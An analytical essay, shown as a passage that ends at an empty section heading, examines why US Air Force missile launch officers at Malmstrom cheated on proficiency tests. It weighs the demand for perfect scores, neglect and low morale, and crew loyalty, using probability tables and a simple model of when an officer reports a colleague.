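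Holmes's team wrote that leaders pushed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" crew commanders and proctors who "take care of" junior officers. The headquarters above the wings had not given clear guidance on what help was acceptable. Senior officers took each test together, and to some crew members even this looked like leaders helping each other with the answers.

There is good evidence that officers believed all this. James heard it at all three bases, Holmes's team heard it in focus groups, and commanders attributed the attitude to one another. It is less certain that commanders promoted people by test score. Fujii-Takamoto writes that officers with higher scores did advance first, but he gives no figures. The belief alone could have made officers cheat.

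### Reason's model of human error

Holmes's team borrowed a model that rests on Reason's (2000) contrast between two ways of investigating a mistake. In the person approach, the investigator looks for someone who was forgetful, careless or morally weak. In the system approach, which Reason preferred, the investigator assumes that people will make mistakes and asks what made this one likely and why nothing stopped it.

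An organization following the model sets up several layers of defense, none of them perfect. Reason compared them to slices of Swiss cheese. A hole in one slice is usually covered by the next, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Suppose an officer skips a checklist step once in 100 times, and the partner overlooks the slip once in 10. If the two lapses are independent, the slip gets past both officers once in 1,000 times. Edward Warren similarly told NPR that officers will occasionally misread one of their hundreds of checklists, and that there are plenty of backup systems when they do.

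Holmes's team concluded that the nuclear force should build a system that "ensures human errors are mitigated and captured", since nobody could eliminate them. Wilson agreed that the zero-defect standard was unrealistic. He said the missile mission already relied on redundant equipment, standard procedures and teamwork.

The accident model fits cheating poorly, though. An officer who texts an answer to a friend does so deliberately, and the friend who receives it is not a layer of defense that failed by accident. Fujii-Takamoto objects instead that the model suits people operating dangerous machinery better than people taking a test in a classroom, and that it led the investigators to neglect decades of Air Force decisions about the missile force.

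The model is more helpful for understanding the tests themselves. A written test is a layer of defense because it can reveal that an officer does not know a procedure before the officer needs it on watch. Copying answers puts a hole in that layer that the scores do not show.

### The odds of a perfect month

After the cheating came to light, the Air Force retested the whole missile force without notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 472 officers took the test and 21 failed, a pass rate of 95.6 percent. Another 27 were on leave. James gave the pass rate as 95.5 percent, but the magazine later reported that figure as the average score. Wilson put the average score at 95 percent.

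The two figures can both be right. Suppose an officer has the same chance, *p*, of answering each of 30 questions correctly. The chance of a perfect score is then *p*^30. The chance of missing exactly *k* questions is C(30, *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*k* × *p*^(30 − *k*), where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose the *k* missed questions. An officer passes with three or fewer misses, so the chance of passing is the sum of the chances for *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. If *p* is 95.5 percent, that sum is 95.6 percent, the same as the pass rate on the retest.

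| Chance of answering a question correctly | Passes one test | Scores 100 on one test | Scores 100 on all three tests in a month | Fails at least one of 36 tests in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5% | 96% | 25% | 1.6% | 80% |
| 98% | 99.7% | 55% | 16% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.98% | 74% | 40% | Under 1% |

Even an officer who answered 99 percent of questions correctly would have about 2 chances in 100,000 of getting through a year of tests without missing a question.

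These figures assume that every test has 30 equally hard questions, that missing one question does not make missing another more likely, and that all officers have the same accuracy, which stays constant all year. If half of the officers had 99 percent accuracy and half had 92, the average would still be 95.5, but about 41 percent would score 100 on a given test instead of 25. The real differences between officers were probably smaller, because only 89 percent would pass in this example, well below the rate on the retest. Officers may also have done better on the regular tests than on the retest, because they had a study packet and a practice test beforehand.

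An officer who had to score 100 every time therefore needed luck as well as knowledge. Commanders could have found their best officers without requiring perfect scores, by comparing averages over a year. Over the year's 1,080 questions, chance would typically move the average of an officer with 95.5 percent accuracy by only about 0.6 of a percentage point, so an officer with 99 percent accuracy would stand out clearly, even with ten or so wrong answers.

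The arithmetic also shows why officials said that no one had needed the answers to pass. Wilson said this at the Department of Defense's March briefing, calling the officers bright, and Lowther wrote the same a year later. For any single test, they were probably right about most of the officers.

The retest is much less convincing evidence that officers could pass without cheating when a full year of tests is considered. The Pentagon press secretary said the retest's pass rate was in line with historical averages. If officers normally failed about 4.4 percent of their tests, the average officer would fail one or two of the 36 tests in a year, and weaker officers would fail more. An officer who failed came off watch and could lose an instructor's job, so some officers had good reason to fear a failing score as well as a 97. Officials did not say how many of the 21 who failed the retest were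 implicated in the cheating, so the results do not rule out that some cheaters needed help to pass.

The retest is also evidence against the idea that nearly everyone in the missile force was cheating to get perfect scores. Officials said the average score was also in line with the traditional average. If most officers had been using shared answers to score 100, the average should have dropped noticeably on an unannounced test. The cheating uncovered at Malmstrom was too limited to cause such a drop. If 100 of the force's 500 officers had raised their scores from 95.5 to 100, the average would have risen by less than one point.

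### What perfect scores hid

Ryan Guiberson, an Air Force pilot and political scientist at the Air Force Academy, argues in *Spiraling Down to Perfection?* (2015) that commanders who demand perfect scores and get them learn very little from them. He writes that busy commanders attend to whatever looks most urgent, and a unit with perfect scores seems to need no attention. They spend less time developing their junior officers, and problems grow unnoticed. Perfect scores also make it impossible to tell the best officers from the worst. Commanders then have to rely on personal judgment when choosing whom to promote, and officers with identical scores suspect favoritism.

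Guiberson thought the demand for perfection damaged honesty as well. Officers knew that their scores were a poor measure of how well they did the job, and they could see that their leaders knew it too. They became cynical and started treating honesty on tests as separate from honesty elsewhere. Some told Holmes's team that working together on a test was cheating but that there were "different levels of cheating".

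Malmstrom's commanders received a flattering inspection result while the cheating was going on. The wing failed a nuclear inspection in August 2013 and passed a repeat inspection in October. Stanley said his people were "walking out with a perfect score and their heads held high", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Officers were still texting each other about the tests in November. The inspection result may have been accurate, since the wing's earlier trouble seems to have been with its security forces, but Stanley could not tell from it that his launch officers were cheating.

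Guiberson's argument is weaker for leaders closer to the crews. Some squadron and group leaders told Holmes's team that they were "not so much surprised that the test compromise had occurred" as surprised at how it happened. This and the survey evidence that squadron leaders knew of improper behavior suggest that high scores had not completely misled them. Perfect scores may have given them a reason not to look further, since finding the cheating would have meant reporting worse results to their own superiors.

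### Pressure and personal responsibility

At the March briefing, a reporter told Wilson that the talk of perfection sounded "almost like an excuse" for cheating. Welsh had already said that nothing excused the officers' breach of integrity, as Garamone reported. The Air Force changed the tests but also disciplined the officers, so it did not treat the pressure as a defense.

Reason's approach also allows people to be blamed for cheating. He argued that people will report errors only in a "just culture", where they broadly agree on which acts deserve blame. Missing a question about a complicated procedure normally doesn't, but secretly passing on the answer does. At Malmstrom, officers believed they would suffer for missing questions, while some of their leaders overlooked the passing of answers. An officer could see that the system was bad and still be responsible for deciding to cheat.

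The demand for perfect scores less easily explains why about half of Malmstrom's launch officers were never implicated. Pressure can make cheating more common without making everyone cheat. Officers who planned to leave the Air Force had less need for a perfect record, and those who were very good at tests had less need for help. If the official explanation is right, cheating should have been most common among officers who wanted to become instructors but could not reliably score 100 on their own. Holmes's team could have checked this by comparing the ambitions and past scores of officers who cheated and officers who did not, but its published findings include no such comparison.

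The spread of cheating could also have added to the pressure. Once several officers in a squadron were scoring 100 with the answers on their phones, an honest officer averaging 95 or 96 would have looked weak. That officer could cheat too or accept a lower ranking. The demand for perfection and the librarians' messages would then have reinforced each other, and neither alone would fully explain the cheating.

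The Air Force faulted leaders both for micromanaging and for not knowing about the cheating. These criticisms could both be true, because commanders could easily have interfered too much in daily operations while knowing too little about how their officers got their scores. Wilson's example of micromanagement was a lieutenant or captain at a launch site who would not make a routine decision without calling a squadron or group commander for permission. The same commanders mostly stayed out of the classroom and judged the tests by their results.

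### The tests after 2014

The Air Force changed the grading almost immediately after the Holmes report. Officers still needed 90 percent to pass, but the wings now recorded only whether they had passed. Wilson also wanted to borrow from the Air Force's testing of aircrews, who receive a file of possible questions in advance. Officers have little reason to share stolen questions if everyone already has them.

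By February 2015, according to Lowther, the wings had replaced the monthly tests with an extra monthly session in the Missile Procedures Trainer, where crews could practice without losing their right to stand watch over a mistake. The Air Force still compared officers, though. Little told NPR that simulator performance and reputation among peers would count for more in promotions. A simulator session is harder to fake than a written test because an instructor is watching. But giving weight to peers' opinions may make officers more reluctant to report one another.

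Written tests later returned, with much lower stakes. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Training and Certification* (2025), as amended on 2 December 2025, calls for at least two "knowledge assessments" every three months. Officers take them individually, with an instructor supervising, within 24 hours of a training session. The assessments should be open-book. The instructor goes over any wrong answers with the officer, and the wing uses the results to look for trends without attributing them to individuals. Officers also need at least 16 hours in the simulator every three months, half of them on realistic standardized scenarios. The amendment was to last no more than a year, so it expired in early December 2026 unless the command had renewed it or added it to the main instruction.

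Air Force Global Strike Command covers formal evaluations in a separate volume, *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT) Crew Standardization and Evaluation* (2024). Separate volumes existed before the reforms; Fujii-Takamoto cites ones on training and evaluation from 2011 and 2013. The missile bases had still mixed training with evaluation in practice, so keeping names off the results is a more important change than having two sets of rules.

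These reforms are only a weak test of whether the demand for perfect scores caused the cheating. If cheating stopped after 2014, the new grading might be the reason, but the Air Force had also punished dozens of officers, replaced Malmstrom's leaders and put more money and staff into the missile force. It changed the grading at all three bases, leaving no wing under the old system for comparison. Officers also have almost nothing to gain by cheating on an open-book test that does not affect their careers, whatever led their predecessors to cheat.

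The old test scores could provide a better check. Honest officers who answered 95.5 percent of questions correctly would have scored 100 on about a quarter of their tests. If Malmstrom's officers scored 100 on three-quarters of theirs, and officers at the other two wings did not, the pressure they all shared could explain only part of the cheating. Similarly high rates at all three bases would strengthen the view that the demand for perfect scores caused the cheating, and would also suggest that the Air Force had missed cheating at Minot and F.E. Warren.

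## The view that low morale and a neglected mission caused it

Launch officers wanted perfect scores partly because many of them wanted to stop working underground. Lowther and Fujii-Takamoto both blame that unhappiness on choices the Air Force made after the Cold War, when it had less money and was busy fighting other wars. In their view, two decades of neglect made it easier for officers to break the rules.

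### Mission, money and manpower

Lowther agrees that officers cheated to get perfect scores and avoid punishment, but he calls this the simple answer. He looks for a fuller answer in what happened to the missile force's mission, money and manpower after the Soviet Union collapsed.

During the Cold War a launch officer could see why the job mattered. In 1992 the Air Force disbanded Strategic Air Command, which had run the bombers and missiles, and gave the missiles to a command that focused mostly on fighter aircraft. A year later it moved them again, to Space Command, and merged the missile and space careers. Officers who wanted promotion learned the saying "If you're not in space, you're not in the race". While other airmen fought in Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan, launch officers stayed at their posts on the plains. A series of expert studies also recommended scrapping their missiles. Lowther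 thinks that officers who believed nobody valued them and their careers were going nowhere became more likely to make mistakes and to break rules on purpose.

Their working conditions gave them the same impression. Some crews drove up to three hours to their posts, often in vehicles with more than 200,000 miles on them. The launch control centers had parts from the 1960s and a long list of overdue repairs.

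Staffing is the part of the argument most directly linked to the tests. Missile crews are on watch every hour of the year, so a wing that loses staff cannot cut back its operations. Lowther argues that staff cuts led to mistakes, that the Air Force responded with tougher inspections, and that the inspections put more pressure on already overworked people. Many current and former officers told him that this emphasis on inspections, instead of more people and money, had helped motivate the cheating.

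### Who made the missile force what it was

Fujii-Takamoto objects that the Holmes report blamed the missile force's leaders for problems they had inherited. He analyzes the scandal using a model by the management writers Lee Bolman and Terrence Deal, which covers an organization's structure, treatment of staff, internal bargaining and culture.

His most specific argument is about how the Air Force chose its launch officers. New officers listed the careers they wanted, and those with the best records were most likely to get their choice. Few put missiles near the top, so the missile force received many of the weaker candidates. The Air Force then began assigning officers from all levels of performance to the missile force. This raised the standard but brought in people who felt their hard work had earned them nothing. Many left the service as soon as they could. Those who stayed and rose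 had done well under the existing system, so they had little reason to change it when they returned as commanders.

Few people at the top of the Air Force could speak for the missile crews. According to Fujii-Takamoto, the headquarters staff was down to one lieutenant colonel with nuclear experience before a reorganization in 2009. Only two officers who started on missile crews had ever become four-star generals.

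Fujii-Takamoto's criticism of the Holmes report is partly fair. Holmes's team focused on testing and leadership, as Wilson had asked, but it also criticized the shortage of mid-level officers in the squadrons and the career path that rewarded officers for leaving crew duty. Fujii-Takamoto looks more closely than the team did at how the Air Force had arrived at these arrangements, but he gives no figures for the quality of recruits or the number who left. He also acknowledges that he had little experience of the missile force and that his main source, the Holmes report, mixes fact with opinion.

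The Pentagon had known about the neglect since at least 2008, when its Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management wrote that investigations of two earlier incidents had revealed "a serious erosion of focus, expertise, mission readiness, resources, and discipline" in the Air Force's nuclear work.

### How unhappy the launch officers were

That same year the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, surveyed more than 8,000 people who worked with nuclear weapons. According to the Center for Public Integrity, only 37 percent of the Air Force respondents wanted to do nuclear work until they retired, compared with 62 percent in the Navy and 83 percent in the Army. However, the survey covered nuclear personnel in general and took place three years before the first recovered text message.

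Two smaller surveys focused on launch officers. A former officer at Minot surveyed 99 of them for a doctoral dissertation published in 2010, and 71 said they had not chosen the assignment, according to CBS News' *Troubles with U.S. nuke program run deep*. In 2014 Holmes's team held a focus group with 15 trainees at Vandenberg, none of whom wanted to be a launch officer, according to the Associated Press. The trainees had not yet stood a watch, so they must have been reacting to the job's reputation.

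The Vandenberg result may exaggerate the problem. If 71 of every 99 trainees did not want the job, the chance that a random group of 15 would include no one who wanted it is (71/99)^15, or less than 1 percent. Trainees in a group discussion may have been reluctant to admit they liked a job that everyone else was complaining about.

The most detailed study is *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014), from RAND, a research organization that works for the Air Force. Maj. Gen. Michael Carey, who commanded the three missile wings, asked RAND for help in November 2012 because he was worried about misconduct and stress. The researchers held 30 focus groups at the three bases between December 2012 and February 2013, while officers at Malmstrom were texting each other test answers. Of the 127 participants, 15 were spouses and only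 13 were launch officers.

Participants rated how stressful their jobs were and answered ten questions about burnout, covering feelings such as hopelessness and being trapped. The researchers counted an average burnout score of 4 or more as a sign of burnout. Five of the nine groups of military personnel show the pattern:

| Group | People | Stress (1–7) | Burnout (1–7) | "I enjoy my job" (1–5) |
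|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch officers | 13 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Junior security forces | 20 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Missile-site chefs | 5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Maintenance team chiefs | 8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Missile-site facility managers | 9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Launch officers reported more stress than any other group and tied for the highest burnout. But the maintenance team chiefs, who worked at the same remote bases, in the same weather and with aging equipment, enjoyed their jobs and showed no burnout. Old trucks and dirty buildings alone therefore probably do not explain the launch officers' unhappiness. In written comments, 12 of the 13 launch officers complained about leadership or the organization's culture, 11 about staffing and eight about working conditions. Those answers support the manpower part of Lowther's argument better than the money part. They also fit the official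 explanation, because participants in many jobs complained of micromanagement and said they were afraid of making a single mistake.

Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent about 500 crew members, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The study's lead author told reporters that a larger sample was needed to confirm the findings. An Air Force spokesman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine that commanders should consider the study alongside others, including one with more than 3,500 participants. However, Hardison and colleagues note that the Air Force's own recent surveys had also found some aspects of morale lower in the missile force than in the service as a whole.

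Some evidence goes against this view. *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (Burns, 2014) reports that the Pentagon advisers who praised the nuclear force in April 2013 also thought morale had improved since 2010, though it could have improved and still been poor. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Carey publicly described morale at Minot as "not bad" but told fellow Americans on an official trip to Moscow that his force had the worst morale.

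### What the court-martial figures can show

If neglect led people to break rules, misconduct should have been unusually common in the missile force, and at first sight it was. The court-martial rate per person was 129 percent above the Air Force average in 2011 and 145 percent above it in 2012, according to CBS News. Administrative punishments were 29 and 23 percent above average in those years.

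Hardison and colleagues offer several explanations unrelated to morale. A crackdown on one drug ring accounted for part of the rise in courts-martial. The missile force was young, and young people get into more trouble. Its commanders may also have punished offenses that others would have let pass. The researchers did not have time to adjust the figures for any of this. They still found the rates worrying, because the Air Force had screened many of these people for reliability and could have expected them to behave better than average.

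The figures are even less informative about launch officers, who made up only about 6 percent of the roughly 3,200 people at Malmstrom. Most of the others were enlisted airmen in jobs such as security and maintenance. Commanders could also punish only the misconduct they found out about. Malmstrom's rate of nonjudicial punishment fell between 2010 and 2012, even though officers were sharing answers by November 2011.

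### Carelessness at Minot

The 2013 trouble at Minot is better evidence that morale affected launch officers' work. After the crews did poorly on an inspection that March, Lt. Col. Jay Folds, a senior operations officer there, sent them an angry email that leaked to the press. He wrote that the wing was finding "such rot in the crew force" that officers from other bases had to come and stand watches. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Folds accused crew members of deliberately breaking rules, questioning orders and belittling their own work. He told them to turn off their televisions, stop sleeping with the blast doors open and do better on their tests.

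Burns and the Daily Herald's *Reported troubles in the nuclear force* both state that the wing took 19 officers off watch that April. Other accounts give 17, and the difference may be two officers whom the wing removed after the first group.

The officers Folds described did the minimum and ignored rules that seemed pointless, as one would expect from bored and resentful people. The officers at Malmstrom behaved differently, at least on tests. They took risks to get perfect scores, when someone who had stopped caring could have settled for 90 percent.

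### Perfect scores as a way out

An officer could dislike the work and still care a great deal about the score if a high score was a way to escape the job. The Center for Public Integrity reports that officers told Air Force focus groups they most wanted to stand fewer watches. The usual way to do that was to become an instructor or evaluator, and officers could lose those posts by failing a test. Fujii-Takamoto concludes that crew members saw advancement as their escape from boredom.

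This makes low morale part of the official explanation. Commanders' use of test scores gave officers a reason to want 100, and an unpleasant job made the reward more valuable. It also suggests that the most tempted would have been officers who hated the underground watches but hoped to stay in the Air Force, since those waiting to leave had less to gain.

Neglect may also have made cheating easier to excuse. A launch officer who finished a tour at F.E. Warren in 2013 told the Associated Press (via CBS News) that his peers saw the threat of full-scale nuclear war as "simply non-existent". If officers did not expect to use what the tests covered, copying an answer could seem harmless. But he also said his colleagues worked hard, so doubts about the mission did not necessarily make people careless or dishonest.

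### A cause or a background condition?

Blair says copying was already widespread at Malmstrom in the early 1970s, when Strategic Air Command still ran the missiles and the Soviet threat gave crews an obvious purpose. If he is right, neglect after the Cold War cannot have started the cheating. Fujii-Takamoto himself traces the heavy inspections and the demand for perfection to that command. So at least some of the pressures behind the cheating existed when the missile force had prestige and a clear mission.

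Cheating also occurred where careers seemed more attractive. Lowther writes that the Secretary of Defense learned of cheating in the Navy's nuclear program while the Air Force was investigating Malmstrom. In the 2008 survey, Navy respondents were far more willing than Air Force respondents to stay in nuclear work. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered weapons personnel and the sailors who cheated may have had other jobs.

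Neglect looks more like a condition that strengthened other causes than a sufficient cause of its own. Even with new trucks, clean launch centers and plenty of staff, officers would have had a reason to share answers as long as promotions seemed to depend on perfect scores. Most of that reason would have disappeared if the scores had stopped mattering, even if the trucks had stayed old.

Staffing may be the exception. A squadron with more mid-level officers might have noticed the cheating or given lieutenants someone to tell. But the Air Force seems to have been slow to see a shortage. Hardison and colleagues describe a 2012 staffing study that concluded the launch officers' work required 82 fewer people than previously estimated, although they could not tell whether the decrease reflected a reduction in the number of launch centers.

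### The money and people that came afterward

The Air Force acted on the neglect explanation as well as the official one. Soon after the scandal broke, Wilson started the Force Improvement Program, in which junior airmen and officers interviewed 835 of their peers about what was wrong, surveyed another 1,800 people and made more than 300 recommendations. The program did not examine misconduct, so its findings are evidence about working conditions but not about why officers cheated.

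By February 2015, according to Lowther, the Air Force had moved $160 million to the missile mission. It bought 95 four-wheel-drive trucks, replaced tools that were up to 40 years old, and began deep cleaning launch centers for the first time. Global Strike Command received funding for 1,102 more posts, over 700 of them in the missile force. Each missile squadron was to get two assistant operations officers, who would rank between its commander and the young crews.

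Some of these ideas predated the scandal. Hardison and colleagues recount that Air Force personnel staff recommended extra pay and a medal for nuclear duty after a 2009 survey of the missile force. The Air Force changed some assignment policies but adopted neither proposal at the time. It introduced a medal only after the cheating scandal.

The change most relevant to cheating may have been a new career plan, under which officers would spend three years on crew duty and then three as instructors or evaluators. If nearly everyone could expect to move on after three years, nobody would need a perfect record to leave crew duty. Officers might still compete for the best later jobs.

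Lowther returned to all three bases a year after the investigation and interviewed more than 50 people. He found a "stark contrast" with his first visit and reported that the Air Force had carried out or begun 98 percent of the program's recommendations. His interviews are a less reliable measure of morale than a repeat of the earlier surveys, since he spoke to wing commanders and other leaders as well as junior staff. A fall in misconduct would not have proved that the money worked either, because some kinds were already falling. Reported spousal abuse in the missile force dropped from 21 cases per 1,000 people in 2010 to 12.4 in 2012, according to CBS News, and courts-martial were declining by late 2013.

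Fujii-Takamoto writes that the Air Force thought well enough of the approach to start a similar program for drone crews in 2015. But he worried that improvements would stall whenever the service's leadership changed. Experienced launch officers told Lowther they feared that a new commander would move the money and people elsewhere, as had happened after the Cold War. Lowther thought the reforms' future would depend on the Air Force's commitment over the next five to 15 years. He was writing only one year into the reforms, and Fujii-Takamoto little more than two, so neither could show whether better staffing and morale would last.

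## The view that loyalty among crew members turned checking into covering

Launch officers who wanted perfect scores could get help from the people they worked with. Several former officers have told reporters that commanders read their deputies' tests and pointed out wrong answers before the deputies handed them in, which these former officers describe as looking after a teammate. On this view, the Air Force trained its officers to catch each other's errors underground, and loyalty led them to keep doing it in the classroom, where the wing was testing for those errors.

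### Help from commanders to deputies

Brian Weeden, who served at Malmstrom in the early 2000s, gave NPR the clearest account. New deputies worked with commanders who had been on the job for at least a year and a half. For the first couple of months with each new deputy, Weeden read the deputy's test before the deputy turned it in and said which answers to recheck.

He said he pointed out mistakes without giving the right answers. That would often have been enough help. Former officers told Time that two of the three monthly tests were open-book, so a deputy who knew which questions to revisit could search the manuals again. The test on emergency war orders was closed-book, and officers took it in a classified classroom they called "the vault". Even on that test, learning that an answer was wrong narrowed a deputy's choices from four to three.

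Edward Warren, at the Wyoming base, first received this help and later gave it. He told NPR that he was "repulsed" when an instructor first warned him about cheating. Once he was on crew duty, he thought he could either accept a poor career or "join in with your fellow launch officers and help each other out". He said most people joined in, and that cheating was especially common among newcomers.

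The unnamed instructor who spoke to Time recalled that some commanders urged junior officers to accept help, telling them that taking the tests alone was noble but would never lead to promotion. He also said that cheating had sometimes saved him from failing, which contradicts the Air Force's position that officers cheated only to turn a pass into a perfect score.

Even when help went only from the commander to the deputy, each officer covered for the other. The commander, who had seen the deputy's work, kept the wrong answers from the wing, and the deputy kept quiet about the commander's breach of the rules.

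Officers could also pass the custom on, because a deputy who became a commander after about two years would then have a new deputy to help. About five such handovers could have taken place between 2001, when Weeden arrived at Malmstrom, and the first recovered text message in November 2011, though nobody has shown that the custom continued unbroken.

### Weeden's defense

Weeden acknowledged that some people would call this cheating. He argued that a new deputy who did badly on an early test would be penalized over the next three or four years, and that this penalty "far outweighed any ethical violation" on his part.

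He had reason to worry about beginners. Suppose a new deputy answers 90 percent of questions correctly on average. On a 30-question test, this deputy would miss more than three, and so fail, about 35 percent of the time, and would have about a 73 percent chance of failing at least one of the first month's three tests. If a commander's hints led the deputy to correct half of the wrong answers, those chances would drop to about 6 percent and 17 percent. The 90 percent is an invented figure, and real deputies may have done better, but modest help could decide whether a beginner started out with a failure on record.

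The defense is weaker on what the wing lost. A wing most needs accurate scores in an officer's first months, when instructors can still fill gaps in the officer's knowledge. The deputy's knowledge also mattered underground, because the two-person rule requires each officer to be able to recognize the other's mistakes. An experienced commander could make up for what a deputy didn't know, but a deputy who had never learned a procedure could not catch the commander's mistakes in it.

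Weeden could also have coached his deputies before the test without breaking any rule. By early 2015, Lowther writes, the Air Force was moving to make crew commanders responsible for training their deputies, which would let a commander help a beginner openly. It was also returning instructors from the support squadron to the missile squadrons.

### What the crews counted as help

Weeden and Edward Warren spoke only for themselves, but Holmes's team heard about a similar custom from officers still serving in 2014. According to Guiberson, these officers described a norm that strong test takers should help weak ones, and said it weighed heavily on them. The investigators concluded that this norm had "blurred the line between acceptable help and unacceptable cheating".

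They also blamed the wings' monthly training, which was the same for deputies and commanders. According to Fujii-Takamoto, they found that it discouraged deputies from asking questions and put extra pressure on commanders to help during the tests.

The officers probably understood the rules better than the phrase "blurred the line" suggests. In the interviews that Guiberson quotes, they acknowledged that working together on a test was cheating, but added that "integrity is subject to the environment created by leadership". Weeden agreed with NPR's host that a college would not accept even a tip about a question. The officers seem to have been unsure which kinds of cheating anyone would punish.

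Some leaders also saw making things easy for the crews as a way of taking care of them. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* quotes a 2013 email in which Folds announced to the crews at Minot the end of an environment where leaders had "handed things to you on a silver platter" because they thought that was how to take care of a crew force. He did not say that those things included test answers, but a year later Holmes's team used almost the same words when it wrote of commanders and proctors who "take care of" junior officers.

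Marc Ambinder, a columnist for The Week, offered the most generous reading of this custom. He wrote that crews had treated the tests as group exercises in recall for three decades, and that commanders cared more about team spirit and everyone learning the right answers than about testing each officer's memory. He thought everyone had taken part, but in the newspaper report he reprinted, Weeden said that some officers refused to exchange any information about tests.

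If commanders mainly wanted to know what a crew could do together, they could have tested the two officers together. A reporter asked about team tests at the Department of Defense briefing in March 2014, and Wilson said the Air Force was looking at the idea. A joint test would remove the officers' reason to hide that they helped each other. But it would also conceal the weakness of a deputy paired with a strong crew commander, and the wing might discover this only after giving that deputy a different partner.

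### The missing middle ranks

Crew members were typically 22 to 27 years old, according to the Associated Press, and had few older colleagues to turn to. Fujii-Takamoto explains that after a first tour of about four years, missile officers usually spent the next 10 to 14 years elsewhere before returning to lead a squadron. Holmes's team found that this gap in rank hindered mentoring, and that crew members expressed loyalty to each other instead of to their leaders or the organization. Lowther attributes the gap to repeated staff cuts between 1993 and 2009.

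This made it harder to report cheating. A lieutenant who felt uneasy about a message containing test answers could talk to friends, who might have received the same message, or to a lieutenant colonel who was busy with administration. A captain or major who had recently left crew duty might have been easier to approach, but the squadrons had few majors and sent many of their experienced captains to teach elsewhere.

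Holmes's team also suggested that officers felt torn between "Integrity first," an official Air Force core value, and "Never leave a wingman behind," an unofficial rule from flying, where a wingman is the pilot who protects another aircraft. The team offered this conflict as a possible reason why honor training had failed to prevent the cheating, but did not test it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, airmen told James during her base visits that they had serious concerns about turning in their colleagues, and she said the wingman culture might be working against them. At the March briefing, she announced a service-wide "wingman day" on core values and said that airmen had a duty to act when they saw a peer do wrong. The Air Force evidently hoped to make reporting part of a wingman's role.

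The rank gap explains the silence better than it explains the cheating. Blair remembered copying at Malmstrom in the early 1970s, about twenty years before the staff cuts that Lowther describes. With more majors in the squadrons, deputies would still have needed high scores, though they might have had someone to ask for help before the test.

### A model of the decision to report

Suppose an officer knows that a colleague is cheating. Reporting it makes sense for the officer if

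*pF* + *D* > *S* + *qH*

The terms on the left are the reasons to report. *F* is the penalty for having kept silent, and *p* is the chance that someone will discover the silence, so *pF* is the expected penalty. *D* is the value the officer places on doing their duty. The terms on the right are the reasons to say nothing. *S* is the harm to the officer of being shunned by other officers. *H* is the penalty for help the officer has given or received, and *q* is the extra chance that a report will reveal that help.

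All the numbers below are invented. The penalty for silence is 20 and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, so the expected penalty is 1. Doing one's duty is worth 5, and being shunned is a loss of 4. An officer who once took help would face a penalty of 10 if that came out, and reporting a colleague would have a 50 percent chance of exposing it.

| Officer's situation | Reasons to report | Reasons for silence | Decision |
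|---|---|---|---|
| Never took help | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Report |
| Never took help, but would be reporting a crew partner (shunning costs 7) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 7 + 0 = 7 | Stay silent |
| Took help once as a deputy | 1 + 5 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Stay silent |
| Took help once, but agents are already reading phones (*p* is 50 percent, *q* is 10 percent) | 10 + 5 = 15 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Report |

With these numbers, an officer who never took help will report a colleague if duty is worth more than 3, but an officer who took help once will do so only if duty is worth more than 8. The threshold rises even if the officer is as honest as before. One look at a test paper in the first month of duty is enough to raise it, and it was hard for a new deputy to refuse when an experienced commander offered help.

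An officer's risk of being shunned for reporting cheating also depended on how many others knew about it. The inspector general accepted anonymous reports, which should have protected an officer who reported a large group. If an officer texted answers to 16 people, any of them might have been the source. But if a commander corrected a deputy's test and no one else saw it, the commander would know the deputy had reported it, even if the report was anonymous.

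The silence at Malmstrom is less puzzling if nearly everyone had taken some help. One former officer guessed that perhaps 5 percent of officers took no part in any cheating. In a wing of 190, that would leave about ten who could report others without exposing themselves. If we assume, purely for illustration, that each had a 10 percent chance of doing so over two years, the chance that none would is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If half the wing had known about the cheating and been equally free to report it, the chance of silence would have been less than 1 in 20,000.

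The last row of the table resembles January 2014, when the Air Force told Malmstrom's officers that it had found the messages and asked what they knew. Staying silent had become riskier, and confessing added little to the risk of exposure. Seventeen officers came forward within days, after two years in which nobody had. Many others still didn't. Loyalty or fear must have mattered more to them than it does in this example, or they thought the agents would never get to their messages.

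### Why honest officers might protect cheaters

The model covers one officer at a time. Benoit and Dubra (2004), in *Why Do Good Cops Defend Bad Cops?*, consider the interests of a whole group. They ask why law-abiding police officers support colleagues under criminal investigation, and under what conditions a group benefits from defending its "bad" members.

Launch officers may have benefited in this way. Their commanders treated small errors as serious, and any officer could make one. Under a custom of never reporting a colleague, an honest officer would tolerate other people's misconduct and in return could count on their silence after a slip of his or her own. This could explain why officers who had never taken help also kept quiet, even if they weren't especially afraid of being shunned.

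The comparison with the police is limited because launch officers could cover for a colleague by doing nothing. That requires much less loyalty than actively defending an accused colleague, as police officers do when they speak up for one during an investigation.

If the Air Force had punished a whole squadron for one member's cheating, its officers would have had more reason to prevent cheating. They would also have had less reason to report cheating that had already begun, because a report would have brought punishment on themselves and their friends. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), a law review article on collective punishment, notes that the few earlier articles on the subject praise group liability because it encourages members to monitor each other.

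Severe penalties can also make reports less useful. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models witnesses who risk retaliation. If a court adds up several accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offense, and conviction brings severe punishment, the witnesses' reports in the model can become almost worthless as evidence, and offenses become common. The model has several witnesses and one suspect, while at Malmstrom many of the witnesses were suspects too. The result is still a reason to doubt that harsher punishment alone would have made officers speak up.

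### The sailor who reported cheating at Charleston

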